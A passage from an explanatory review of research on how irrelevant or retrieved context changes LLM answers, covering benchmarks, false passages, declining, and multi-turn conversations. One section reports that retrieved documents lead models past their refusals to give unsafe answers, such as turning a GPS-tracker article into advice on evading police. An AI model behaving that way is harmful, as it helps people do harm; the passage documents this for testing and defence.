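The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most together accounted for 88 percent of the total change.

Each model had its own set of fragile questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so knowing that a question got harder for one model doesn't help predict whether it got harder for another. Measurement noise lowers correlations, but not by enough to explain this result. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's runs into halves, the average correlation between the halves was 0.73. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have shown up as at least 0.22.

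A company therefore can't reuse a list of fragile questions made for somebody else's model, and its own list may no longer apply after an upgrade. In one of Google's Gemma models, the changes measured before the final training stages had a correlation of only 0.01 with those measured afterward.

The model's answers tended to change more when it was already uncertain, with its plain answers to a question divided, which fits the earlier account of narrow logit gaps. The correlation was only 0.21, though measurement noise would have limited it to about 0.43. Uncertainty did not predict whether the answers would get better or worse. Ambiguous wording in the question, as rated by three other models, predicted neither how much the answers changed nor whether they improved.

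The length of irrelevant text matters more than its type. Random webpages, random tokens and a history of unrelated questions and answers all produced instability in gpt-5.4, and the questions they affected partly overlapped. Ten tokens of nonsense measurably affected both gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5. With longer passages, gpt-5.4's worst-tail losses kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while gpt-5.5's levelled off after 100.

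Longer passages also affected different questions than short ones did. For gpt-5.4, the changes after 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with the changes after 100, but at only 0.08 with the changes after 10,000. Testing the refund assistant with a short irrelevant note would therefore reveal little about which requests it gets wrong after a long one.

### Reasoning and training

Letting the model reason before it answers helps a lot. When Zhang and colleagues told gpt-4.1 to think step by step, its INS on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 percent and its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4 percent. WTD fell less on factual questions, from 11.8 to 7.6 percent, presumably because thinking longer doesn't supply a fact that the model can't recall.

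With gpt-5.4, most of the gain came from going from no reasoning to low reasoning effort. Going from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail losses any further. At high effort, calculation slips had largely disappeared, and most of the remaining errors came from solving the wrong problem or applying the wrong rule, which a second check of the arithmetic won't catch.

Irrelevant text can also shorten the reasoning that is supposed to protect against it. At its highest setting, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 2,041 reasoning tokens without the nonsense text and 1,631 with it. Rodionov and colleagues found similar shortening. But gpt-5.4 at high effort wrote slightly more reasoning tokens with the nonsense text than without it.

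Training that makes a model more useful can also make it less stable. Zhang and colleagues tracked Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish copies from every stage of training. Sensitivity to irrelevant text appeared gradually during pretraining, as the model first learned to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, barely changed its accuracy but made it much less stable. The next stage, which trains on preferences between pairs of answers, increased both accuracy and instability.

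Two other open models showed the same pattern. The WTD of gemma-4-12B rose from 24.5 percent before these later stages to 40.7 percent after them. Part of this may be because its accuracy rose from 58.5 to 78.5 percent, which gave it more correct answers to lose. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen3.5-9B, whose WTD rose from 13.7 to 21.3 percent while its accuracy rose by barely a percentage point. These figures come from a different set-up, with 1,000 tokens of context and probabilities read directly from the model, so they are not comparable with those in the table. They also don't show which part of the training is responsible.

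### A pronoun for someone else

Irrelevant text in a prompt is more often a true sentence about the wrong person than nonsense. Kumar and colleagues studied this case in a pronoun test with 360 sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair". Each model chose "she" or "he" at least 200 times with each version of the context. Half of the prompts listed "she" first, and the other half listed "he" first.

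The control prompts began with unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue." These had some effect, but sentences with a pronoun for the other person had a larger effect in four of the five models. All five models shifted towards the gender of that pronoun.

Without the added sentence, four of the five models showed a well-known tendency to choose pronouns that match common stereotypes about the role, as measured by earlier surveys. When the added sentence came first, with a pronoun for the other person, the correlation with stereotypes disappeared in nearly every case. One of Meta's Llama models kept a weaker correlation, but only after a masculine pronoun. A bias test that uses isolated sentences could therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a longer text.

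Repetition alone would be fairly easy to correct for. If every feminine pronoun in the context made "she" 20 points more likely, one could subtract 20 points. No correction of this kind can work for 19 to 52 percent of the sentence pairs, the figure mentioned earlier. Each pair has one sentence about the mechanic and one about the customer, in either order. Kumar and colleagues compared how strongly the two pronouns were associated in each order, then subtracted any change in how common "she" was in each sentence. If anything is left over, the model does not have a fixed leaning for each sentence that the context merely raises or lowers.

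For example, suppose the two pronouns match in 90 percent of runs when the mechanic's sentence comes first, but in 50 percent when the customer's comes first. On a scale from −1 (never match) to +1 (always match), these rates are 0.8 and 0, a difference of 0.8. If "she" is equally common in both orders, there is nothing to subtract from that difference. A model that always repeats the first pronoun would match 100 percent of the time in both orders, so the difference would be zero and plain repetition wouldn't count.

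The exact percentages warrant caution. Kumar and colleagues count any positive remainder, however small, so chance may account for some borderline pairs, although repeating the test on one model at other temperatures mostly gave the same pairs. The result also depends on which pronoun the prompt lists first. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of pairs qualified when "he" came first, compared with 3 percent when "she" did.

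A bigger worry is that the models often misread the sentence. When the researchers asked who the blank referred to and gave two options, accuracy was between 45 and 74 percent. If a model interprets the blank as referring to the customer, it is reasonable for it to reuse the customer's pronoun. But misreading is unlikely to fully explain the results, because the two models that did best on this question, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, also had the largest shares of irreducible pairs. The study did not test people on the same task for comparison.

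### Remarks, user details and opinions

Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, added text closer to what real users write. They took questions on mathematics, health and safety and inserted a remark before or after them. Some remarks were wrong answers or false statements, one was simply "Are you sure?", and some were comments on the same topic that didn't contain the answer. In a second experiment, a simulated user mentioned a first language or insurance status, or wrote in a particular style. They tested models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families and reported two rates:

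degradation rate = share of originally correct answers that become wrong

flip rate = share of all answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right

On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the topical comments had the strongest effect, with a degradation rate of 27.2 percent, and the simulated users produced rates of more than 17 percent.

These rates aren't compared with how often answers would change without an added remark. Suppose a model answers every question correctly 80 percent of the time and the remark has no effect. Among the answers that were right the first time, 20 percent will be wrong the second time by chance. Kondrup and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so some unknown part of the 27.2 percent is random variation. They averaged five runs, which makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the errors that occur by chance.

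Also, some of the remarks are relevant. A false statement about the problem is misinformation, and a patient's insurance status could properly affect medical advice. A checking model confirmed an unchanged task in only 35 percent of the edited safety questions, partly because it refused to check some of them.

Irrelevant text can also change a model's responses to questions of opinion, which have no correct answer. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, had small open models respond to the 62 statements of a political questionnaire after reading the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a topic such as a sink, a chair or jazz. They repeated this with forty combinations of question wording and instructions, always at temperature zero. Some paragraphs moved the political score in a consistent direction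 whatever the wording, so these effects don't cancel out as the gains and losses on benchmarks mostly do. Among the odder responses, one compared the purpose of a sink to that of an economic system, and another began by explaining that, as a sink, the speaker had no personal beliefs. The main results come from a version of Llama altered so that it would not refuse, because the original declined to take a clear position about 35 percent of the time.

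The details added to Sauter and Schirmer's moral dilemmas, by contrast, were meant to matter. Most models shifted furthest when the text spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule. People in their survey shifted least in response to those consequences, by 8.3 points, and more when the text described vivid suffering (10.5 points) or when the person at risk was a relative or friend (12.2 points).

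A model can also agree with people on the plain dilemmas without reacting to the details as they do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human majority on half of the plain dilemmas, but its shifts for relatives and friends barely correlated with people's. An older and much smaller Mistral-based model agreed with people on only 35 percent of the plain dilemmas, yet its shifts for consequences and suffering were fairly similar to theirs. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance. The evidence is firmer that models which kept strictly to the rule in the plain dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so a model's strictness on a standard test doesn't show that its answers will stay steady when the details change.

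### When a stable average is enough

If irrelevant text changes which requests the refund assistant gets wrong but barely changes its average accuracy, the effect matters little to a shop that cares about its total number of wrong refunds. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 requests and has a WTD of 12 percent. It will make about 12 extra wrong decisions in the worst 100 requests and, if average accuracy is stable, about 12 fewer in the rest. The average is the right figure for choosing between two models or estimating a yearly cost.

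An average score stops being enough when gains in one place can't make up for losses in another. A customer who is wrongly refused gets no benefit from someone else's lucky approval. If an assistant sends money to the wrong account or deletes a file, a better answer on the next task won't reverse it.

Gains and losses can also fail to cancel within one task. Take two steps that must both succeed, each with probability p. If irrelevant text raises one by d and lowers the other by d, the average is unchanged, but the chance that both succeed goes from p² to

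(p + d)(p − d) = p² − d²

Small shifts cause little loss. When p is 0.8 and d is 0.1, the task's success rate falls by one percentage point. When p and d are both 0.5, it falls from 25% to zero. WTD measures the large shifts in the tail, which cause the serious losses.

Context flips are harder to fix than ordinary random errors. If an assistant gets the kettle question right 80 percent of the time, the shop can run it five times and take the majority answer, which is right about 94 percent of the time. But if a page about the loyalty scheme lowers the assistant's accuracy to 20 percent, the majority answer is right only about 6 percent of the time, because all five runs include the same page. Repeating the question helps only if the irrelevant text changes between runs. Running a guard model several times on the same long conversation has the same problem.

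## Retrieved documents

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the irrelevant text. In a RAG system, a search program chooses the text by looking for passages that resemble the question. When it picks the wrong passage, the topic is usually close to the right one, which makes the passage harder for a model to ignore than random letters.

### From question to answer

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, describe retrieval with a short formula. A retriever takes the question q and returns the k documents that match it best, Dₖ = {d₁, …, dₖ}. The model G then produces the response

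r = G(i ⊕ Dₖ ⊕ q)

where i is an instruction, such as to answer only from the documents, and ⊕ stands for the template that joins the parts into one prompt. In their own system the documents were about 20 million paragraphs of Wikipedia, k was five, and the retriever was BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question.

The answer can change at every step:

- The search depends on the wording of the question. "Can I have my money back?" shares no words with a page headed "Returns and refunds", so a retriever that matches words may miss it.
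- The software cuts documents into passages beforehand, and a cut can separate a rule from its exception.
- A small k may leave out the right passage, while a large k lets in more near misses.
- The template sets the order of the passages and tells the model how to use them. Because it joins everything into one sequence of tokens, a document can also bring in instructions that the operator never wrote.
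- The model reads the result with all the sensitivities described earlier.

A change of wording therefore affects both the search and the model. An and colleagues observed this when they added text to harmful questions to overcome a model's refusals. The additions worked well with the documents retrieved for the original question, but less well in the full system, where they also changed the search results.

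### Four cases

How a model should treat a retrieved passage depends on whether the passage is correct and whether the model would have answered correctly without it.

| | Document right | Document wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right without it | Give the answer and cite the document | Keep the answer and mention the conflict |
| Model wrong without it | Adopt the document's answer | Decline, or pass the question to a person |

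When a document disagrees with what the model learned in training, the model can't tell directly whether the document corrects a mistake or introduces one. A good policy has to rely on other clues, such as the document's date and source, or how well known the fact is.

When retrieved documents conflict, the operator can sometimes decide in advance which one the model should follow. For example, a shop's assistant should always follow the shop's own policy page on refunds, because other shops' terms don't show what this shop offers. No single page has that authority on questions about medicine or history.

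In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested how well models follow such a decision. They first established what each model believed, counting only answers it gave consistently under several phrasings. Then they showed it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. When told to answer from its own knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 percent with an agreeing passage, 71.8 percent with an absurd one and 33.7 percent with a plausible contradiction. It had the opposite problem when told to use only the passage, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. The plausible passages came from real sources that gave another acceptable answer, so these scores measure how well the model kept to the designated source, not how often it was factually wrong.

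### How often a false passage wins

The most direct measurement of the top-right case comes from Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*. They took passages that supported the correct answer and edited one statement so that it supported a specific wrong answer. Then they counted how often a model adopted the wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without documents. A strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. A permissive one let it overrule them. The table gives the share of correct answers lost on a set of trivia questions, in percent, averaged over three positions of the false statement:

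| Model | Strict instruction | Permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 10.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 22.3 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3 | 26.0 |
| Search-R1 | 49.6 | 41.3 |

Search-R1 is one of four models in the study that developers had trained to use search results. All four lost more correct answers than the general-purpose models, even under the permissive instruction. This is consistent with them relying on whatever the search returns, although they also differ from the general-purpose models in other ways.

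The strict instruction brought no visible benefit in return. With unedited passages, the seven commercial systems scored almost the same under both instructions, an average difference of 0.1 points. Zhou and colleagues also tested two small models on questions the models had got wrong without documents. The strict instruction raised the rate of harmful replacements by 14.0 and 9.7 points, but any increase in useful corrections was too small to distinguish from chance. These were general-knowledge questions, however. A permissive instruction would be riskier in the shop, because the model can't know the shop's policy from training.

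Under the strict instruction, models lost an average of 37.0 percent of their correct answers when the false statement was near the end of a passage, compared with 31.4 percent when it was near the beginning and 30.3 percent when it was in the middle. A follow-up test on two models confirmed only that the end position was worse, and only under the strict instruction.

Jeripity Venkata (2026) reports much higher figures in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. He put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the false answer at least 97 percent of the time, even for the best-known facts. Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the choice of questions. His five models answered only 40 to 62 percent correctly without the added sentence, so they often had no correct answer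 for it to override.

The prompt probably matters more. A bare statement followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, and his prompt did not tell the model what to do about a conflict. When he told the models to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence in 6.1 percent of cases and Claude in 7.6 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick still followed it in 50.6 percent and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8 percent. When he told them to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence nearly every time.

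How researchers write the false passage also matters. Zhou and colleagues changed one statement and left the rest in place, so other details could still point to the right answer. Jeripity Venkata uses the same idea to explain why two earlier studies disagreed. In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, and models ignored the altered text about 47 percent of the time. When Jian Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages written around the false claim, models accepted the claim about 96 percent of the time.

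Telling a model to look for conflicts between a retrieved passage and its own knowledge can improve accuracy. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions with altered passages. It answered 63.0 percent correctly with an ordinary prompt and 73.5 percent when told to overrule the passage if it conflicted with established facts. Accuracy rose to 78.1 percent when the model had to state the passage's answer and its own, compare them, find the disputed claim and then decide. Three Claude models gained 2.2 to 4.6 points from this longer procedure, but they had started higher, at 76 to 79 percent. Gemini itself had written the alterations, which may have made them less likely to mislead other models.

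Without any passage, Gemini scored 44.7 percent, so even the altered passages helped more than they hurt. Accuracy with an ordinary prompt was much lower, at 15.0 percent, when Chen and colleagues supplied text that stated a popular misconception as fact, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. An output validator that compares an answer with its source would miss these errors, because the answer agrees with the source.

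More searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports that one plausible document can mislead research agents, which run many searches before they write, even when other records contain the right answer. In some failures, the agent had already retrieved the decisive counterevidence.

### Which answers can be moved

A false document is less likely to change a model's answer about a well-known fact, at least once the model has stated that fact. In another part of his study, Jeripity Venkata asked the question first, left the model's answer in the conversation, and then wrote that a new source disagreed. Claude switched to the false answer for 95.3 percent of the most obscure facts and 71.7 percent of the most popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The rate fell from 94.6 to 71.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6 to 53.8 percent for Llama, but was about 95 percent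 for both groups with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the message told the model that the source disagreed, some of the extra resistance may come from that warning and not from the earlier answer.

Popularity is only a rough guide to a single question. The work of Hu and colleagues on repeated assertions, described earlier, gives a more exact account. Suppose that the rest of the prompt has total weight W in an attention average and pulls the logit gap towards r, where a positive gap favors the model's original answer. Each of N copies of a contrary sentence has weight 1 and pulls the gap towards s. In this simplified picture,

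gap = (W × r + N × s) / (W + N)

Let W be 10 and r be 4. If s is −50, a single copy makes the gap negative and the answer flips. If s is −2, the answer flips at the 21st copy. If s is +1, the gap shrinks towards 1, so no number of copies will flip the answer.

The value of s can be positive even when the sentence asserts the other answer, because the network also adds what it learned in training about whatever the sentence mentions. A false claim about a famous city can therefore still call up the truth. The formula leaves out a real model's many layers and the effect of distance on each copy's weight. Hu and colleagues' own predictions, which allow for both, were about as accurate when the repeated assertion was true as when it was false.

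Hu and colleagues tested a bare assertion on models with up to 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well their result carries over to retrieved documents. If it does, five copies of one press release can shift an answer only up to a limit, while a passage with new content can change that limit.

Training data may contain several versions of a fact that changes over time, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls intra-memory conflict. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which facts with more of this conflict were harder to update through context. This is a problem for RAG, since changing facts are a main reason to use it. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect in mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film. Once he took popularity into account, it made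 no difference how often people had edited the database entry on the subject.

### Which passages a model uses

Models also respond to features of a passage that have little to do with whether it is correct. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* traces when this begins in training. It uses a measure called AUROC, the probability that a passage the model used scores higher on some feature than a passage it didn't use. A value of 0.5 means the feature is unrelated to whether the model used the passage.

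Supervised fine-tuning made all four Llama and OLMo models more likely to use passages that shared words with the question, read fluently and were short. The same stage also made Olmo 3 less stable after nonsense text. The small Llama model that the researchers followed step by step did not get better at answering from context as these preferences grew, which suggests that it had learned a shortcut for judging relevance.

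The next stage, training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, returned the small Llama model's preference for shared words roughly to its level before fine-tuning. It increased that preference in a larger one trained on other data. In the larger model's dataset, the preferred responses shared more words with the question than the rejected ones did, by a wider margin than in the small model's dataset. This is a comparison of only two datasets, but it suggests that developers could reduce the bias by balancing such features in their training pairs. A final stage of reinforcement learning left the bias mostly unchanged.

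These findings are all correlational. The researchers compared existing passages rather than rewriting one passage in several styles, so short passages may also have differed from long ones in other ways. If the preference is real, the shop's long, legalistic policy page is at a disadvantage against a brief forum post that happens to repeat the customer's words.

A confident tone has a less certain influence on whether a model accepts a passage. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites earlier work that examined this influence. According to Jeripity Venkata, assertive wording increases acceptance in controlled tests, but in real documents it has almost no relation to whether the model uses them.

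### True passages that don't answer the question

A passage can be entirely true and still lead to a wrong answer. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, wrote 959 multiple-choice questions to test this. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, for example, a near miss would give the correct figure for 2016. A matching false passage would present the 2016 figure as the one for 2015, so that both pointed to the same wrong option. The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, on questions that each model could answer unaided. The table shows how often they chose the wrong option that the passage supported, in percent:

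| Misleading passage | Alone | After the right passage | Before the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, but about another time, place or entity | 29.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| False | 75.4 | 3.9 | 38.1 |

One OLMo model was misled by 72.8 percent of near misses, which raised the first figure considerably. The other five models averaged about 21 percent. Near misses did almost no harm when the right passage was also present, since the two don't contradict each other, so they are dangerous mainly when the search fails to find the right passage. False passages were still harmful when the right passage was present, especially when they came first. In these prompts the passages followed the question, so the first passage was also the nearest to it, and the experiment can't separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being near the question.

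Failure to detect the mismatch explains only some of the errors. When asked separately whether a near miss applied to the question, the models correctly answered no in 62.4 percent of cases. On those questions, they still chose the wrong option 20.3 percent of the time when given only the near miss.

### When to decline

If the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer, a model can answer from memory, guess or decline, and it often makes the wrong choice. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* cites a 2025 study by Joren and colleagues in which strong models often invented an answer when the documents were insufficient. An and colleagues told models to use only the supplied documents and then supplied five random ones. Phi-3-Medium, a Microsoft model, still answered 28.8 percent of the questions correctly, which it must have done largely from memory. GPT-4o answered 2.9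 percent correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.9 percent. Answering from memory is unacceptable when a shop uses a model to decide refunds, because the decision could rest on other shops' terms.

How readily a model should decline depends on what an error costs. Count a right answer as 1, declining as 0 and a wrong answer as −c. If p is the probability of being right, answering is better than declining when

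p − c × (1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong refund decision does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should decide only when it is more than 80 percent likely to be right.

The same scoring shows that an instruction to decline can reduce right answers more than wrong ones. Wang and colleagues told their models to answer only from passages that applied to the question, and otherwise to choose "insufficient information". With only a near miss in the prompt, wrong answers fell from 31.0 to 15.2 percent, but right answers fell from 56.8 to 7.0 percent because the models declined 77.9 percent of the time. On these figures, the instruction is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. The balance would be better on questions the models couldn't answer from memory, because declining would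 lose fewer right answers. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7 to 91.3 percent when the prompt contained only the right passage.

An assistant that declines to answer can sometimes still help. If it has the policy page but no delivery date, it can ask the customer for the date. If it has only the page about the loyalty scheme, it should search again or refer the request to a colleague.

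### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

Retrieval can also affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. An and colleagues tested this with 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models from 2023 and 2024. Each model answered once without documents, once with instructions to answer only from five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, and once with the paragraphs and permission to add its own knowledge. Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, labelled the responses as safe or unsafe.

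Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with documents, with large increases in unsafe responses. Permission to add their own knowledge made little difference. The table shows the share of unsafe responses for five of the models, in percent, with the documents-only results split by whether the retrieved paragraphs were themselves harmful:

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
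|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Harmful documents were more dangerous but appeared in only 5.3 percent of the retrieved sets. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate was 0.947 × 7.9 + 0.053 × 31.5, or about 9.2 percent, and harmless documents accounted for roughly four fifths of it. Gemma-7B seems to be an exception only because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22.2 percent of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the text.

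An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe responses that followed harmless documents and found two patterns. Sometimes the model repurposed the information, for example by using a text about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added harmful details from memory, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which consists mostly of plain questions, doesn't carry over well to summarizing sources. A single document was enough to change a model's behavior, and more documents tended to make it worse.

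*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) repeated part of this work with tighter control over the documents. It tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Documents containing the answer produced the most unsafe responses in every model. Documents on the same topic without the answer raised the rate clearly in Qwen-2.5-7B and slightly in Phi-4, while the other three models stayed at or below their rate without documents.

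The two studies' results may differ partly because the researchers defined a harmless document differently. An and colleagues counted a document as harmful only if two models both flagged it, so some of their "harmless" paragraphs may have contained usable information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser deliberately left out the document with the answer. The models and questions also differed, and the later study ran each test only once. Its results support the narrower claim that documents without the answer can make some models less safe. For example, Qwen refused one question when it had no documents. When given documents on the topic, it noted that they lacked the answer and then supplied harmful steps from memory.

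Random documents led to the fewest unsafe responses in all five models, so a longer prompt alone is not enough to cause the problem. But many of the safe responses were refusals for lack of information. For example, a model may refuse a question about a weapon because the retrieved article is about gardening. That refusal is not based on the danger of the request, so the model may comply once the search returns a more relevant document. A test that counts all refusals as safe would not detect this risk.

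*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports a related weakness in agents that decide for themselves when to search. Refusal rates fell on all four of its benchmarks once agents could retrieve information, and safety instructions in the prompt mostly recovered only a small part of the loss. A model's safety without documents also doesn't reliably predict its safety with them. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when the documents were on topic. An operator therefore has to test the model with the documents it will retrieve, and test any guard model that reads those documents the same way.

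## Conversation history and summarised history

A support chat builds up context of its own, even when the software retrieves no documents. Each time the customer writes, the software sends the model the whole conversation again, and the model computes its reply from that text. Before the third reply, the context is

C₃ = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃)

where each u is a message from the user and each a is a reply from the assistant. The model's own words are therefore part of its input. If a₁ contains a wrong guess, every later reply depends on that guess unless somebody removes it.

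Suppose a customer writes "I want to return my kettle", and the assistant, which has no delivery date, replies that the 30-day return period has passed. The customer answers that the kettle came 24 days ago. The prompt now contains the delivery date, but it also contains the refusal. The copying effect described earlier makes a second refusal more likely.

### Instructions spread over several turns

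Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this kind of failure by splitting test questions that models answer well across several messages. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting rate in separate messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation.

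The test used 600 instructions from six tasks: writing Python code, writing database queries, calling software functions, solving school mathematics problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three conditions, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. Every model scored lower on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and the average loss was 39 percent of the original score. GPT-4.1's score, for instance, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 percent on code and from 93.0 to 46.0 percent on database queries.

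In the third condition, the model received all the pieces as a list in a single message. Scores averaged 95.1 percent of those for the original instruction, so the rewording explains very little of the loss. The number of pieces also mattered little. In a smaller test with two models and 31 instructions, performance was much less reliable even when the instruction came in only two parts.

Translation was an exception. When a user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, two OpenAI models translated it about as well as when they got it all at once. Each new pair of sentences could be translated separately. In a maths problem about making snowballs, by contrast, learning later that some of them melt changes the answer.

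Laban and Hayashi found that the models failed because they proposed full solutions before they had the facts, built on their earlier wrong attempts, gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote long replies full of assumptions. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were on average 33 percent longer, which left more room for assumptions.

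### Aptitude and unreliability

The ten runs of each instruction allowed Laban and Hayashi to separate what a model can do on a good run from how much its runs differ. With every run scored from 0 to 100, they defined

aptitude: A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability: U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16 percent on average and raised unreliability by 112 percent. For the same split instruction, a good run scored about 50 points more than a bad one. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models mostly keep the ability to solve the task but don't recover once a conversation goes wrong.

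The two measures exaggerate this contrast because four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong. If a model succeeds in nine runs out of ten, the usual way of calculating percentiles gives A = 100 and U = 10. If it succeeds in only five, A is still 100, but U rises to 100. The chance of success has nearly halved, yet the whole drop is counted as unreliability. The results therefore show that most split instructions remained solvable in at least a few runs, which is a weaker claim than saying the models kept nearly all their ability.

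Lowering the temperature did not help much. With the model and the simulated user both at temperature zero, unreliability was still about 30 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, compared with 2.8 and 6.8 when they received the complete instruction. A server can return different text even at temperature zero, and in a conversation, one different word in an early reply can change the user's next message and everything after it.

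### Results on newer models

The loss has shrunk since 2025. When Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, the average loss was 33 percent, down from 39, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20 percent.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same six tasks on five models at temperature zero. Splitting the instructions lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so a ranking from single-message tests can be wrong for conversations.

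*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that retrieval improved answers, but that every retrieval method it tested still did worse, on average, when the question came in pieces.

A long history by itself seems to harm strong models less. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 kept 94.0 percent of its correct answers when the conversation became much deeper, while open models lost far more of theirs.

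### Mismatched intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but dispute the diagnosis. Training rewards helpful answers, so a model with too few facts answers for an average user instead of asking questions. If the user then adds a fact without objecting to the answer, the model can take this as approval of its guess. They write the probability of a response R as a sum over the possible intentions I behind the conversation C:

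p(R | C) = Σ_I p(R | I) × p(I | C)

The first factor is the ability to carry out a known request, and the second is the ability to work out what the request is. In their view, a split conversation damages only the second.

Their remedy is a mediator, a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The main model then answers the rewritten request. Another model had written the mediator's instructions, after comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same tasks. The table gives the average score on four of the six tasks, in percent:

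| Model | Complete instruction | Split over turns | Restated by the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(GPT-5.2's four scores on complete instructions actually average 91.1, which makes its loss slightly smaller.) Restating the request recovered more than half of the loss in all three models. GPT-4o-mini scored only 54.7 percent with an ordinary summary and 56.5 percent with a memory system that retrieves facts about the user. Liu and colleagues infer that the models still had the facts but lacked information about how the user wanted them applied.

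Two of the earlier results suggest that much of the mediator's benefit could come simply from hiding the earlier conversation from the main model. When Laban and Hayashi joined the user's messages into a list without interpreting them, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 percent on the same four tasks, well above the mediator's 73.9, although the two studies started from similar scores. In another test, the simulated user ended the split conversation by repeating every piece in one last message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 percent, compared with 90.9 when it got the list in a fresh conversation. The request was equally explicit both times, so the 14-point gap must come from the conversation that preceded it.

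Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models and better training cannot close the gap on their own, because the missing information isn't in the context. That is true if a user never states a requirement, but in this benchmark the user's messages together always contain the full task. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training recovered 75 to 100 percent of the loss on multi-turn mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues also cite as evidence a nearly constant loss of about 60 percent across the models in the original study, but that figure appears to be the share of the score the models kept, which varied from 50.5 to 66.1 percent.

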